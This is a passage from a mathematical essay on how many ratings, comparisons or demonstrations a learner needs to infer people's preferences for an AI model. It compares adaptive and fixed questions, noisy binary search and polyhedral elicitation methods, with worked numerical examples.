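The proof uses linearity to show that both $-h$ and $\tfrac12(f_1 - f_2)$ produce zeros. Adaptive questions can be far more powerful when their numerical answers are not linear. Krieg and Ullrich describe an algorithm that recovers a list of $m$ numbers to any desired accuracy with $\lceil \log_2(m+1) \rceil + 1$ adaptive questions, whose answers change continuously with the numbers but not linearly. Recovering 1,000 feature weights would take 11 of these questions, compared with 1,000 linear questions, adaptive or not.

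They do not recommend the algorithm. It depends on an elaborate colouring of the space of all possible lists, its advantage shrinks sharply if the answers contain even very small errors, and they think this type of question is probably too powerful to be realistic. The algorithm does show that exact numbers alone are not enough for the theorem.

### Classes without symmetry

The proof also works if the class is symmetric about some known function $c$ rather than about zero, because the learner can subtract the answers for $c$ from those it receives and work with $f - c$. Krieg and colleagues use the same fact when they note that shifting a class leaves its error floors unchanged.

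Suppose that $x$ now measures how safe a behaviour is, and that people's scores never fall as safety increases. With the same slope limit, the slope of the score $f(x)$ is always between 0 and 1. This class of functions is symmetric about $x/2$, because the slope of $x - f(x)$ is also between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore applies, even though the class is not symmetric about zero ($-f$ falls wherever $f$ rises). Knowing the direction of the preference halves the floor for ten ratings from 0.05 to 0.025, and adaptive questions don't lower it further.

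The result changes if scores can rise abruptly. Krieg and Ullrich consider rising functions with values between 0 and 1 that increase by at most $t^\alpha$ over a distance $t$, with $\alpha$ below 1. For $\alpha = 1/2$, a step of 0.01 in safety can raise the score by 0.1. The class is still convex, but it has no centre of symmetry. Because the abrupt rises could be anywhere, a non-adaptive learner has to space its ratings closely everywhere and needs 1,250 of them to guarantee an error of 0.01.

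An adaptive learner can rate both ends of the range, then keep rating the midpoint of any stretch whose end ratings differ by more than 0.02 until no such stretch is left. Within each remaining stretch, the score lies between the ratings at its ends, so a value halfway between them is wrong by at most 0.01. Because the score rises by at most 1 in total, fewer than 50 stretches of any one length need splitting, and the learner finishes after at most 359 ratings. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 5,000 adaptive ratings or 125,000 non-adaptive ones. In general, the adaptive error falls roughly as $(\log n)/n$ and the non-adaptive error only as $n^{-\alpha}$.

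Krieg and colleagues use another class to show the effect of missing symmetry. An intention in this class can naturally be read as a set of numbers for how much people mind each of many possible mistakes by an assistant. The mistakes form a tree, in which each kind has two more specific kinds below it. People mind a specific kind no more than the general kind above it, and the numbers are nonnegative and add up to at most 1.

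A non-adaptive learner that asks 97 questions, each about one kind of mistake, misses at least 30 of the 127 kinds in the top seven levels of the tree. For any kind it misses, people may mind that kind and every kind above it by 1/7 each, or they may mind only the kinds above it. The learner gets the same answers either way, so its worst-case error is at least 1/14, or about 0.071.

An adaptive learner can start at the top and then repeatedly ask about the two kinds directly below the highest-rated kind it has not yet explored. After 97 questions it has looked below 48 kinds. If people minded some unrated mistake by more than 1/50, they would also mind those 48 kinds, and the nearest rated kind above the mistake, by more than 1/50. Together with the mistake's own number, these 50 numbers would total more than 1, which the class rules out. Every unrated number is therefore between 0 and 0.02,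 and an estimate of 0.01 is wrong by at most 0.01. If the questions may also ask for weighted sums of many numbers, non-adaptive learners do better, but Krieg and colleagues report that the gap still grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

For convex classes in general, the non-adaptive floor is at most $4(n+1)^2$ times the adaptive one, or 484 times for ten questions, a result that Krieg and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Novak. The proof again uses a fixed list of questions, this time the ones that the adaptive learner asks when the truth is the centre of a ball inside the class. If the ball extends in $n+1$ independent directions, $n$ linear questions leave at least one direction untested. The two opposite points of the ball in that direction give the same answers as its centre, so the adaptive error is at least the radius of the ball. The last step is to limit how much wider the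 whole class can be than the largest ball inside it, and *The adaptation problem for nonsymmetric convex sets* (1996) provides inequalities of this kind.

The true limit is probably much lower than $4(n+1)^2$. Krieg and colleagues have since shown that the gain grows no faster than about $n^{3/2}$ in the long run, and Krieg and Ullrich know of no convex class on which it grows faster than $n$.

### Classes that are not convex

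Suppose people approve of every setting up to some limit $t$ and are indifferent to all settings beyond it, so the score is 1 up to $t$ and 0 afterwards. The class contains all such score functions and, to make it symmetric, their negatives. It is not convex, because averaging the functions with limits 0.3 and 0.6 gives a function that equals 0.5 between those limits, and no function in the class takes that value.

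Error here means the average error over all settings. Nine non-adaptive ratings leave the limit uncertain by about a tenth of the range, and the worst-case error is slightly above 0.05. An adaptive learner can use bisection, since a score of 0 means the limit is lower and a score of 1 or −1 means it is not. After nine ratings, its error is at most 1/512, or about 0.002. Each further adaptive rating halves this error, whereas a non-adaptive learner would have to double its number of ratings to halve its own.

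The proof fails here at the step that takes half the difference between two intentions. If the intentions have limits of 0.3 and 0.6, half their difference is a block of height 0.5 between those two settings. This block is outside the class, so the adaptive learner's guarantee does not cover it. Without convexity, no factor such as 2 or $4(n+1)^2$ limits the gain from adaptive questions.

Adaptive questions may also help on a *cone*, a class that contains every positive multiple of each of its members and so places no limit on their size. *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (2013) uses cones instead of balls for this reason. The algorithms it analyses determine as they run how many function values they need for a required accuracy, so they use more for a steep function than for a flat one. Novak (1996) surveyed 140 references in *On the power of adaption* and concluded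 that the value of adaptive questions generally depends very much on what one knows about the problem beforehand.

### Whether human goals are symmetric

Symmetry about zero would mean that for any goal people might have, they might equally well have its exact opposite. For example, if someone might want an assistant never to delete files, someone else might want just as strongly for it to delete as many as possible. This is implausible for most basic concerns.

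Symmetry about a known centre is easier to accept. It means that people can differ from a typical view by the same amount in either direction, which seems reasonable for the length or formality of an assistant's replies. The class is also symmetric when a learner knows only a separate range for each feature weight, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for politeness, with the midpoints of the ranges as its centre. Symmetry seems much less reasonable for harms. Most people may hardly mind most mistakes but mind a few a great deal. Nobody can mind a mistake less than not at all, so departures from the typical view are large in only one direction. Weights that cannot be negative and must add up to 1 also form a lopsided class when there are three or more of them.

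Convexity requires that a compromise between two possible goals also be a possible goal. Trade-offs between speed and thoroughness probably meet this condition, but absolute rules do not. One person may forbid an assistant to read private messages and another may allow it, but this does not imply that anyone holds a position in between.

If a team's class of possible goals is convex and symmetric, the team can send all its rating questions to many people at once, and its guaranteed worst-case error will be at most twice that of the best adaptive method. If the possible goals include strict limits or a few strong, hidden objections, waiting for each answer before choosing the next question could be worth the delay.

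### Learners that choose questions at random

The factor-of-2 theorem covers only learners that choose each question based solely on the earlier answers. Learners that also make random choices are usually judged by their expected error over those choices, for the intention that makes this error highest. This measure assumes that people's goals do not depend on the learner's random choices, which is a mild assumption. However, a learner with a low expected error can still have a large error on a particular run.

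In 1996 Novak asked whether, for convex and symmetric classes and linear questions, some constant factor limits the gain from adaptive questions for randomised learners too. The problem stayed open for more than 25 years, until Heinrich found that no such constant exists. In his first counterexample, the gap between adaptive and non-adaptive errors grows as $n^{1/8}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

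Heinrich (2023), in *Randomized Complexity of Vector-Valued Approximation*, raised this to $n^{1/2}$ using only questions about single values. The unknown in his problem is a table of numbers, where each row could stand for a type of task and each entry for the score of one behaviour in that task. A few rows may contain much larger numbers than the rest. The adaptive method samples random entries from every row to estimate how large its numbers are, taking the median of several estimates to guard against unlucky samples. It then reads the rows with the largest estimates in full and sets all the others to 0. A non-adaptive learner has to distribute its questions before it knows which rows have the large numbers.

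These examples all required the learner to estimate many numbers at once. Heinrich's 2024 paper shows that a gap of order $n^{1/4}$ is possible even when the learner estimates only the mean of the whole table. Deterministic learners estimating a single number gain nothing from adaptive questions, so this gain depends on the learner's random choices.

The largest gap, of order $n$, comes from Kunsch and Wnuk (2024), in *Uniform approximation of vectors using adaptive randomized information*. The learner has to estimate every number in a list of $m$ numbers to within $\varepsilon$, where their absolute values add up to at most 1. At most $1/\varepsilon$ numbers (20 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$) can be as large as $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the task is mainly to find them. The method assigns the numbers to groups at random, with enough groups that two large numbers rarely share one. It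 asks for sums of many numbers with random plus and minus signs, and uses the answers to pick out the groups that seem to contain a large number. It then uses adaptive questions to locate the large number within each selected group, and asks for its value directly. The number of questions grows only with $\log\log m$, compared with $\log m$ for non-adaptive methods.

Such questions suit sensors better than people. Hardly anyone could report the sum of 5,000 scores, half of them with the sign reversed. Heinrich's two-stage method asks only for individual ratings and is much closer to being practical for a team.

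For a budget of 10,000 questions, $n^{1/8}$ is about 3, $n^{1/4}$ is 10 and $n^{1/2}$ is 100. These figures do not predict what a team would gain on one fixed task, because they leave out constants and logarithmic factors and the problems behind them grow with the budget. In the examples with gaps of order $n^{1/2}$ and $n$ for weighted sums, the length of the list grows exponentially with the number of questions.

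Krieg and colleagues determined how large the gain can be by comparing the most flexible learners, which are adaptive and randomised, with the least flexible, which use no randomness and fix all their questions in advance. The table gives the largest possible ratio between the two errors, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class of possible intentions | Root-mean-square error | Any measure of error, including the largest error |
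|---|---|---|
| Shaped like an ellipsoid | no growing gain | $n^{1/2}$ |
| Convex and symmetric | $n^{1/2}$ | $n$ |
| Convex only | at most $n$ | at most $n^{3/2}$ |

An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and here it means the unit ball of a Hilbert space, in which distances obey Pythagoras's theorem. The entries for ellipsoids and for convex, symmetric classes are exact, because examples reach them. The entries for classes that are only convex are upper limits, so the true values could be lower. The same table applies if the learner that fixes its questions in advance may choose them at random, so randomness alone cannot always make up for the lack of adaptive questions.

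The underlying inequality is weaker for small budgets than the table might suggest. For a convex and symmetric class, $2n - 1$ fixed questions achieve an error of at most $12n$ times the geometric mean of the best errors that adaptive, randomised learners achieve with 0 to $n - 1$ questions. With $n = 10$ the factor is 120, so the result limits how fast the gain from adaptive questions can grow but barely constrains it at a budget of ten. When the largest error matters, Krieg and colleagues prove a similar bound, with $6n$ in place of $12n$, for fixed questions that each ask for a single rating, even if the adaptive learner may ask for any weighted sum.

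### How the budget grows with the number of settings

So far the assistant has had one adjustable setting. Now suppose it has ten, each between 0 and 1, and the score changes by no more than the largest change in any one setting. Then changing all ten settings by 0.1 changes the score by at most 0.1. This is the natural extension of the slope limit, and the class is still convex and symmetric.

A rating determines the score to within 0.05 only for combinations whose settings all lie within 0.05 of the rated ones. These combinations form a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1 and a volume of $0.1^{10}$. Covering the whole range takes at least $10^{10}$ such cubes, and a regular grid with ten values per setting uses exactly that many. Guaranteeing an error of 0.05 therefore takes ten billion ratings, compared with ten for a single setting. One person giving a rating every second would need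 more than 300 years. Adaptive questions cannot reduce this number, because the error here is the largest error, for which the factor of 2 disappears.

More generally, the worst-case error after $n$ ratings of $d$ settings is at least $\tfrac12 n^{-1/d}$. A single rating in the middle of the range guarantees an error of at most 0.5, and a million ratings of ten settings leave a worst-case error of at least 0.125. With ten settings, halving the error takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many ratings. Numerical analysts call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

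Requiring the score to be smoother may not remove the curse of dimensionality. Krieg and Ullrich report that, for functions of 100 settings with derivatives of every order, all between −1 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 1 still takes at least $2^{50}$ ratings, or about $10^{15}$. The curse remains for these functions even if the learner chooses its questions adaptively and at random and can ask for any weighted sum of ratings.

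If the learner only has to estimate the average score over all combinations of the ten settings, the lower bound that Krieg and Ullrich prove for an error of 0.05 is about 9,500 ratings instead of ten billion. Choosing combinations at random helps far more when estimating this average. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the mean of 400 ratings at random combinations has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05, whatever the number of settings. But the assistant cannot learn from an average over all combinations which of them people prefer.

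A more restrictive class has a much larger effect. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of ten known features with unknown weights. Ten exact ratings then give ten linear equations. If no rated behaviour's list of feature values is a weighted sum of the other nine lists, the equations have a single solution, and the learner can calculate every behaviour's score exactly. Nine ratings are not enough, even if the learner chooses them adaptively, because some change in the weights leaves all nine ratings unchanged.

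The learner needs ten ratings instead of ten billion entirely because of what it assumes before it asks anything. Krieg and Ullrich similarly say that, in high dimensions, assumptions about a function's structure are often more useful than assumptions about its smoothness. But a wrong structural assumption is hard to notice. If people care about an eleventh feature that the model leaves out, ten weights can still fit ten ratings perfectly, and the learned scores may be badly wrong for behaviours in which that feature matters. The learner would need at least one more rating to detect the mistake.

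## Comparisons and the large gain from adaptive questions

For exact ratings and a convex, symmetric class of possible intentions, adaptive questions lower the error floor by at most a factor of 2. But people often find it easier to choose between two behaviours than to score either one precisely. A comparison is not a linear question, so the factor-of-2 theorem does not apply to it. In an example with ten settings, 100 adaptive comparisons achieve an accuracy that takes more than 1,000 fixed ones, and the ratio of fixed to adaptive comparisons grows without limit as the required accuracy increases.

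### What one comparison reveals

Suppose the assistant has ten settings and a person's ideal combination of them is a point $x$ in ten-dimensional space. The farther a combination is from $x$, the less the person likes it. In *As you like it*, Massimino and Davenport (2018) use this *ideal point model* to study how many comparisons a learner needs to locate $x$. The learner's error is the distance between $x$ and the learner's estimate of it.

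A person prefers combination $p$ to combination $q$ if $x$ is closer to $p$. Squaring the two distances and cancelling the terms they share turns this into

$$2(p-q)\cdot x \;>\; \lVert p\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2 .$$

The condition is linear in $x$, so the points where $p$ and $q$ tie form a plane (a hyperplane in more than three dimensions) halfway between $p$ and $q$ and perpendicular to the line joining them. The answer shows which side of the plane $x$ is on, so the learner can discard the part of the feasible set on the other side. With a single setting, the plane is a threshold. Someone who prefers 0.3 to 0.7 has an ideal below 0.5, and comparing 0.2 with 0.8 would have revealed the same thing.

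When the score is a weighted sum of features, comparisons also produce planes, but these planes all pass through the origin. Doubling every weight doesn't change any answer, so the learner can find only the ratios between the weights.

A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives the learner at most one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin. It gives less if the learner can partly predict the answer: only 0.47 bits on average if the learner is 90% sure that the person will choose $p$. Exact ratings have no such limit, which is why ten of them could determine ten weights completely. The large gain in this section is relative to fixed comparisons, and exact ratings would still be better if people could give them.

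### The floor for fixed comparisons

If the learner fixes all its pairs in advance, the planes for those pairs divide the space into cells, and any two ideal points in the same cell produce the same answers. The floor on worst-case error depends on how many cells the planes can create.

Lines on a sheet of paper show how to count them. One line makes two cells, and two lines make four. A third line crosses the first two, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece splits one cell in two, so there are now seven cells. Three answers have eight possible patterns, but one of the eight never occurs. In $d$ dimensions, the same argument shows that $m$ planes create at most

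$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}$$

cells, where $e \approx 2.718$ and $m$ is at least $d$.

Massimino and Davenport combine this count with an argument about volume. Suppose that $x$ lies in a ball of radius $R$. At least one cell must then contain a fraction $1/(em/d)^d$ of the ball's volume or more. By the isodiametric inequality, no body of a given diameter has a larger volume than a ball of that diameter. The diameter of this cell is therefore at least

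$$\frac{2R}{em/d} = \frac{2Rd}{em}.$$

With $R = 1$, ten settings and 100 comparisons, this is about 0.074. Two ideal points that far apart can give the same 100 answers, so the worst-case error is at least half this distance, or 0.037. Using the exact sum instead of the simpler bound reduces the maximum number of cells from $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ and raises the lower bound on the error to 0.047.

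Massimino and Davenport also prove that randomly chosen pairs come close to this lower bound, because the number of comparisons they need grows in the same way apart from a logarithmic factor. The spread of the random pairs matters. If it is too small, nearly all the planes pass close to the centre of the ball, and if it is too large, many miss the ball. The constants in the two results are far apart. For ten settings and a diameter of 0.1, the lower bound is 74 comparisons, while the constants in their proof for random pairs give more than a million. They acknowledge that some of their estimates are loose. Together, the two results establish how the number of comparisons grows but give little indication of how many a team would need.

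### The floor for adaptive comparisons

An adaptive learner can compare one pair if the previous answer was "$p$" and a different pair if it was "$q$". Each plane then has to cut only the part of the ball that is still feasible, and the limit on the number of cells no longer applies. What remains is the limit from transcript counting: $m$ comparisons have at most $2^m$ transcripts. Each transcript leaves one feasible set, and together these sets cover the ball, so at least one of them has a fraction $2^{-m}$ of the volume or more. By the isodiametric inequality, its diameter is at least

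$$2R \cdot 2^{-m/d}.$$

For 100 comparisons of ten settings, this gives a diameter of 0.002 and an error floor of 0.001.

Bisection comes close to the adaptive lower bound of 0.001. The ball fits in a cube with sides of length 2. The learner compares two combinations that differ in only one setting, with the threshold at the middle of that setting's remaining range. Ten such comparisons for each of the ten settings use up the budget and shrink every side of the cube from 2 to $2/1{,}024$. The diagonal of the remaining cube is $\sqrt{10}$ times its side, or about 0.006, so its centre is wrong by at most about 0.003. The lowest worst-case error achievable with adaptive comparisons is therefore between 0.001 and 0.003, compared with at least 0.037 for fixed comparisons.

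Bisection reaches a diameter of 0.006 with 100 comparisons, while a learner with fixed questions needs at least 1,190. For a diameter of one millionth, bisection needs 230 comparisons and fixed questions at least 7.4 million. In general, an adaptive learner can halve its error with one more comparison per setting, whereas a learner with fixed questions has to double its total number of comparisons. Because the ball is convex and symmetric, this gain comes entirely from the answers not being linear.

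Bisection requires thresholds that the learner can place freely, and it treats every setting separately. Massimino and Davenport's adaptive scheme instead works in stages. Each stage draws random pairs around the current estimate and halves the region in which $x$ can lie. The next stage halves the spread of the pairs. In their simulations with three dimensions and up to ten stages, using many stages worsened the results when there were few comparisons, because the early estimates were poor and later pairs were centred in the wrong place. With enough comparisons, the error fell exponentially.

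### One-bit measurements of sparse signals

Signal processing has a parallel result. A *one-bit measurement* records only whether a weighted sum of unknown numbers is above or below a threshold, as cheap sensors do. Baraniuk, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals*, consider a list of $N$ numbers of which at most $s$ are not zero. For preferences, these could be the weights of 1,000 features of which only ten matter to a given person. They express the budget as an oversampling factor,

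$$\lambda = \frac{m}{s \log (N/s)},$$

which compares the number of measurements with roughly the number that exact, unrounded measurements would need. In the example with 1,000 features, $\lambda = 10$ corresponds to about 460 measurements.

With standard one-bit measurements, where every threshold is 0, the error cannot fall faster than about $1/\lambda$, even if the learner already knows which numbers are nonzero. Other fixed thresholds do not help much, as counting the cells shows. If only ten known numbers in the list can be nonzero, each measurement is a plane in ten dimensions, and $m$ fixed planes still leave a cell with diameter at least $2Rs/(em)$.

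With adaptive thresholds, Baraniuk and colleagues prove that the error falls as $e^{-c\lambda}$ for some constant $c$. Doubling a budget that gives an error of 0.01 would reduce the error to 0.005 at the $1/\lambda$ rate, and to 0.0001 at the exponential rate. The weights in the sums are random and fixed from the start, and only the thresholds adapt. A first batch of measurements gives a rough estimate, and the thresholds of each later batch are shifted so that the planes pass near the latest estimate. Without the shift, a new plane would be unlikely to cross the feasible region once that region is small, and a plane that misses it produces an answer the learner could have predicted.

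*Adaptive Recovery of Dictionary-sparse Signals using Binary Measurements* (Beheshti, Daei and Haddadi, 2018) extends the method to signals such as images, which are sparse only after a suitable transformation. Its error bound halves with every stage. In one test, an image was split into blocks of 1,024 pixels, and 100,000 one-bit measurements were taken of each block. The adaptive method recovered the image almost perfectly, while two non-adaptive methods failed. With few measurements, the adaptive method was slightly worse than the others. The successful test used about 100 answers per pixel, which is easy for a sensor to supply but would be a lot to ask of a person.

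### Which questions the learner can ask

Adaptive comparisons have an advantage because fixed planes are a restrictive kind of question. Variani, Lahouel and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization*, show this for a single unknown number between 0 and 1. If each question is whether the number lies in some interval, the worst-case error is $1/(2(n+1))$ for $n$ fixed questions and $1/2^{n+1}$ for adaptive bisection. With nine questions, these are 0.05 and 1/1,024, the same values as in the earlier search for the right setting. But fixed questions also achieve $1/2^{n+1}$ if they can be about any set of numbers, because $n$ questions can then determine the first $n$ binary digits of the unknown number, as with the 1,000 goals.

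With ten settings, too, ten binary digits for each setting determine $x$ as accurately as 100 adaptive comparisons do. But the third digit corresponds to a question like "Is your ideal setting between 0.125 and 0.25, or between 0.375 and 0.5, or between 0.625 and 0.75, or above 0.875?" Adaptive comparisons use questions that people can answer.

At the other extreme, the permitted questions may be so weak that choosing them adaptively does not help either. "Is it exactly this one?" was such a question in the search among 1,000 goals, and comparisons can be almost as weak. Suppose a person finds 999 behaviours equally good and strongly objects to one. Any comparison that leaves out the bad behaviour ends in a tie and clears only the two behaviours compared. After 499 ties, at least two behaviours remain untested, so the learner needs 500 comparisons in the worst case to find the bad one, the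 same number it would need if it fixed all the pairs at the start.

Suitable pairs may also not exist. Massimino and Davenport note that a food company can vary the ingredients of its samples freely, but a recommendation system has to choose from its catalogue. If the learner can compare only 20 existing combinations of the ten settings, there are 190 pairs. By the bound for fixed comparisons, even the answers to all 190 leave a feasible set with a diameter of at least 0.039. An adaptive learner chooses from the same 190 pairs, so it may need fewer questions, but its worst-case error stays above 0.019 however many it asks. For larger collections, Massimino and Davenport suggest generating the ideal pair and then comparing the two existing items closest to it. An assistant that writes text can produce new examples on demand, but it may be hard to write two answers that differ only in one respect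 and by a chosen amount.

The gain also disappears if all the answers must arrive in one batch, because the questions are then fixed in advance. Beheshti and colleagues point out that their exponential bound reduces to the ordinary one when there is only one stage. But a few batches recover most of the gain. Suppose the learner splits its 100 comparisons equally between rounds, and in each round spaces its thresholds evenly over the range still possible for each setting.

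| Rounds | Comparisons per setting in each round | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.003 |

Other arrangements of fixed planes might do better than 0.29 in a single round, but none can get below 0.037. Ten rounds achieve the full accuracy of bisection because the learner can ask about all ten settings in each round. A team that sends comparisons to many people at once would therefore wait for answers ten times instead of 100.

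### Mistakes and near ties

Bisection as described so far assumes that every answer is right. If answers are right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%. A single wrong answer makes the learner discard the half that contains $x$, and later questions about the remaining half cannot recover it.

A noisy version of binary search avoids this by adjusting the probability of each possibility instead of discarding any. Suppose a threshold lies in one of 1,000 places and each answer is right with probability 0.6. The learner starts by treating all places as equally likely and asks about the median. It multiplies the probabilities on the side favoured by the answer by 1.2 and those on the other side by 0.8, then asks about the new median. A mistaken answer slows the search, but later answers can correct it.

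*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes how many questions this takes. The main term is $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of places, divided by the *channel capacity*, the most information that one noisy answer can carry. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the capacity is the earlier 0.020 nats, or 0.029 bits, so 1,000 places take about 343 questions. Fano's inequality gave a minimum of 275 for a 90% success rate with any kind of yes-or-no question. Simple threshold questions are therefore nearly as efficient as the most complicated ones, provided the learner adapts. High confidence requires more questions, and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound with a second term for the comparisons needed to rule out the target's immediate neighbours. If the learner may fail only once in 1,000 runs, this term adds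 about 170 questions.

A constant error rate is probably too optimistic for human comparisons, since people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good, and bisection is designed to use such pairs. Gretta and Price study a harder model, introduced by Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg, that allows for these extra mistakes. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 possible levels of independence, and the share of people who find it too independent rises with the level. The learner asks one random person at a time about one level and looks for the point where half of people object. Near that point, each answer is little better than a coin toss, and neighbouring levels may be impossible to tell apart.

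The learner can still succeed if it only has to find a level where the share is within $\varepsilon$ of one half. The main term in Gretta and Price's bound is then $(\ln n)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is again about 345 questions for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 levels. Doubling the number of levels adds only about 35 questions, but halving $\varepsilon$ raises the total to about 1,380. The guarantee applies to the share of people who object, not to the level itself. If that share hardly changes over a wide range, the level found may be far from the crossing point, although few people would mind the difference.

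Karp and Kleinberg had already shown that the number of questions grows in proportion to $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$. But Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats ordinary binary search with repeated questions only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{10^{11}}$. In Gretta and Price's experiments, their own algorithm beat the repeated search with about 1,000 places or more, and the repeated search needed 2.3 times as many questions for a billion places.

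Near ties also limit how long the exponential gain can last. In one of Massimino and Davenport's models, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts each comparison before the person answers. The answer gives only the sign of a noisy measurement, so it cannot contain more information than the measurement. The lower bound for noisy ratings therefore also applies, and the expected error after $m$ comparisons is at least about $0.15\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, even with adaptive questions. Bisection can quickly reduce the error to about the size of the noise, but after that the error falls much more slowly. Baraniuk and colleagues likewise prove exponential decay only down to a noise floor.

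If mistakes can fall anywhere, the guarantees become weak. Massimino and Davenport prove an error bound for fixed comparisons when an adversary may reverse some of the answers. With the constants from their proof, the bound is uninformative once about 0.2% of the answers are wrong. Their method did much better in simulations with five dimensions and 1,000 comparisons, where the error grew rapidly only after the adversary reversed more than about 17% of the answers.

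### Twenty questions with noise

Information theorists study a related problem called *noisy 20 questions*, in which a player tries to locate a hidden point by asking whether it lies in various sets, and some of the answers are wrong. Fixed questions about binary digits, which were perfect for exact answers, do badly when answers are noisy. A mistake in the first digit causes a much larger error than one in the tenth, so the player has to repeat questions about the early digits more often. For ten questions about three digits, with answers that were right 80% or 90% of the time depending on the digit's value, Variani and colleagues found it best to ask about the first digit six times, the second three times and the third once. If each digit needs two more repetitions than the next, ten digits take 110 questions and 20 digits take 420. The error after $n$ questions therefore falls only as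 $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$, while bisection with noisy answers achieves $e^{-cn}$.

Variani and colleagues conjectured that no fixed questions could do better. Zhou and Hero (2019), in *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem*, instead measure the distance within which the learner locates the point with a given probability. With fixed questions, this distance does shrink exponentially as the number of questions grows. Their method divides the space into small cubes, and each question asks whether the point lies in a random collection of them. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about 19 more questions if 90% of the answers are right, and ten if all are. Adaptive questions improve this rate by a factor of only $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted chance of failure, or about 5% for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Nobody could answer questions about a random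 collection of thousands of cubes, so the result is mainly useful as further evidence that the gain from adaptive questions depends on which questions are available.

The gain from adaptive questions also depends on how success is measured. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) describes a result in which several people answer questions about the same target. Asking them in turn, with each question based on earlier answers, reduces the expected entropy (the average uncertainty in bits) by no more than asking them all at once. Zhou and Hero object that entropy gives every digit equal weight, although learning the first digit improves the estimate far more than learning the tenth. A learner that reduces its entropy as fast as possible could therefore have a large error. Even with a better measure, choosing the best next question is not always the best long-term plan. *Unequal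 Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) shows that bisection reduces the variance most in each round among policies that reduce entropy as fast as possible at every step, but this does not make it optimal for a whole budget of questions.

Zhou and Hero also consider noise that depends on the question. In one of their models, answers to questions about larger regions are less reliable. Adaptive methods ask about smaller and smaller regions, so the noise fades and, in the long run, they progress as fast as if the answers were exact. Human comparisons probably get noisier instead, because the pairs become harder to judge as the learner approaches a tie.

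### Polyhedral methods

Marketing researchers have turned these ideas into a procedure for *conjoint analysis*, which estimates how much customers value each feature of a product from their choices between whole products. If a product's value is a weighted sum of its features, each choice cuts the set of possible weights with a plane, so the remaining weights form a polyhedron. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, trace the *polyhedral method* for choosing the next question to Olivier Toubia and colleagues. The method finds a central point of the polyhedron and the direction in which it is longest. It then looks for two products whose plane passes near the central point and cuts across that direction.

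Suppose that an assistant's answers have scores for speed, accuracy and politeness, with weights that add up to 1. The person's earlier choices have narrowed the weight of speed to between 0.2 and 0.6 and the weight of politeness to between 0.1 and 0.2, with the rest for accuracy. At the centre of this feasible set, the weights are 0.40 for speed, 0.45 for accuracy and 0.15 for politeness. The learner offers two equally polite answers, one of which scores nine points higher for speed and eight points lower for accuracy. They tie at the centre because $9 \times 0.40 = 8 \times 0.45$. If the person chooses the faster answer, the weight of speed must be above a threshold of about 0.4 (between 0.38 and 0.42, depending on the weight of politeness), and otherwise it must be below. Either choice removes roughly half of the feasible set.

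A question about politeness could also have removed half of the set, but it would have left the full range for speed. Halving the volume reduces the diameter only if the cuts eventually shorten every long direction. For example, bisecting the range of one setting 100 times would halve the volume 100 times but give no information about the other nine settings.

A wrong choice can remove the true weights from the polyhedron, as it can in bisection. Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair used integer optimisation to handle inconsistent answers by allowing the learner to treat some of them as mistakes. Denis Sauré and Juan Pablo Vielma replaced the polyhedron with an ellipsoid, which according to Zhang and colleagues makes the approach effective even when response errors are frequent.

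Zhang and colleagues' own version, from November 2026, is for people who choose between lotteries. Such choices depend on how much people value each gain or loss and on how they distort its probability. The learner has to find a curve for each of these. It approximates both curves with straight pieces, and the unknowns are the increases along each piece. In general, a choice between two lotteries gives a constraint that contains products of these unknowns, so it does not cut the feasible set with a plane. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the learner to four types of question that give linear constraints. The learner selects the lotteries by solving a series of mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with some whole-number variables. Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated answers by measuring how often the learned curves predicted the same choices as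 the true ones.

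## Demonstrations, explanations and assisted judgement

A comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information. A person can also show an assistant what to do or explain what was wrong with its last attempt, and a single demonstration or explanation can rule out far more possible intentions. Other methods keep the answers simple but help people judge outputs that are too long or difficult to check unaided.

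### What one demonstration rules out

Suppose an assistant can handle a task in several ways, each with known scores for certain features, and the person's intention is a list of weights $w$ for those features. In a demonstration, the person picks the best available action, $a^*$. Their weights must then satisfy

$$w \cdot \varphi(a^*) \;\ge\; w \cdot \varphi(a)$$

for every available action $a$, where $\varphi(a)$ lists the action's feature scores. The learner can discard every intention under which another available action would have been better. With two actions, a demonstration is simply a comparison. With 1,024 actions it contains 1,023 comparisons, but many of them are redundant, since a choice among 1,024 options carries at most ten bits.

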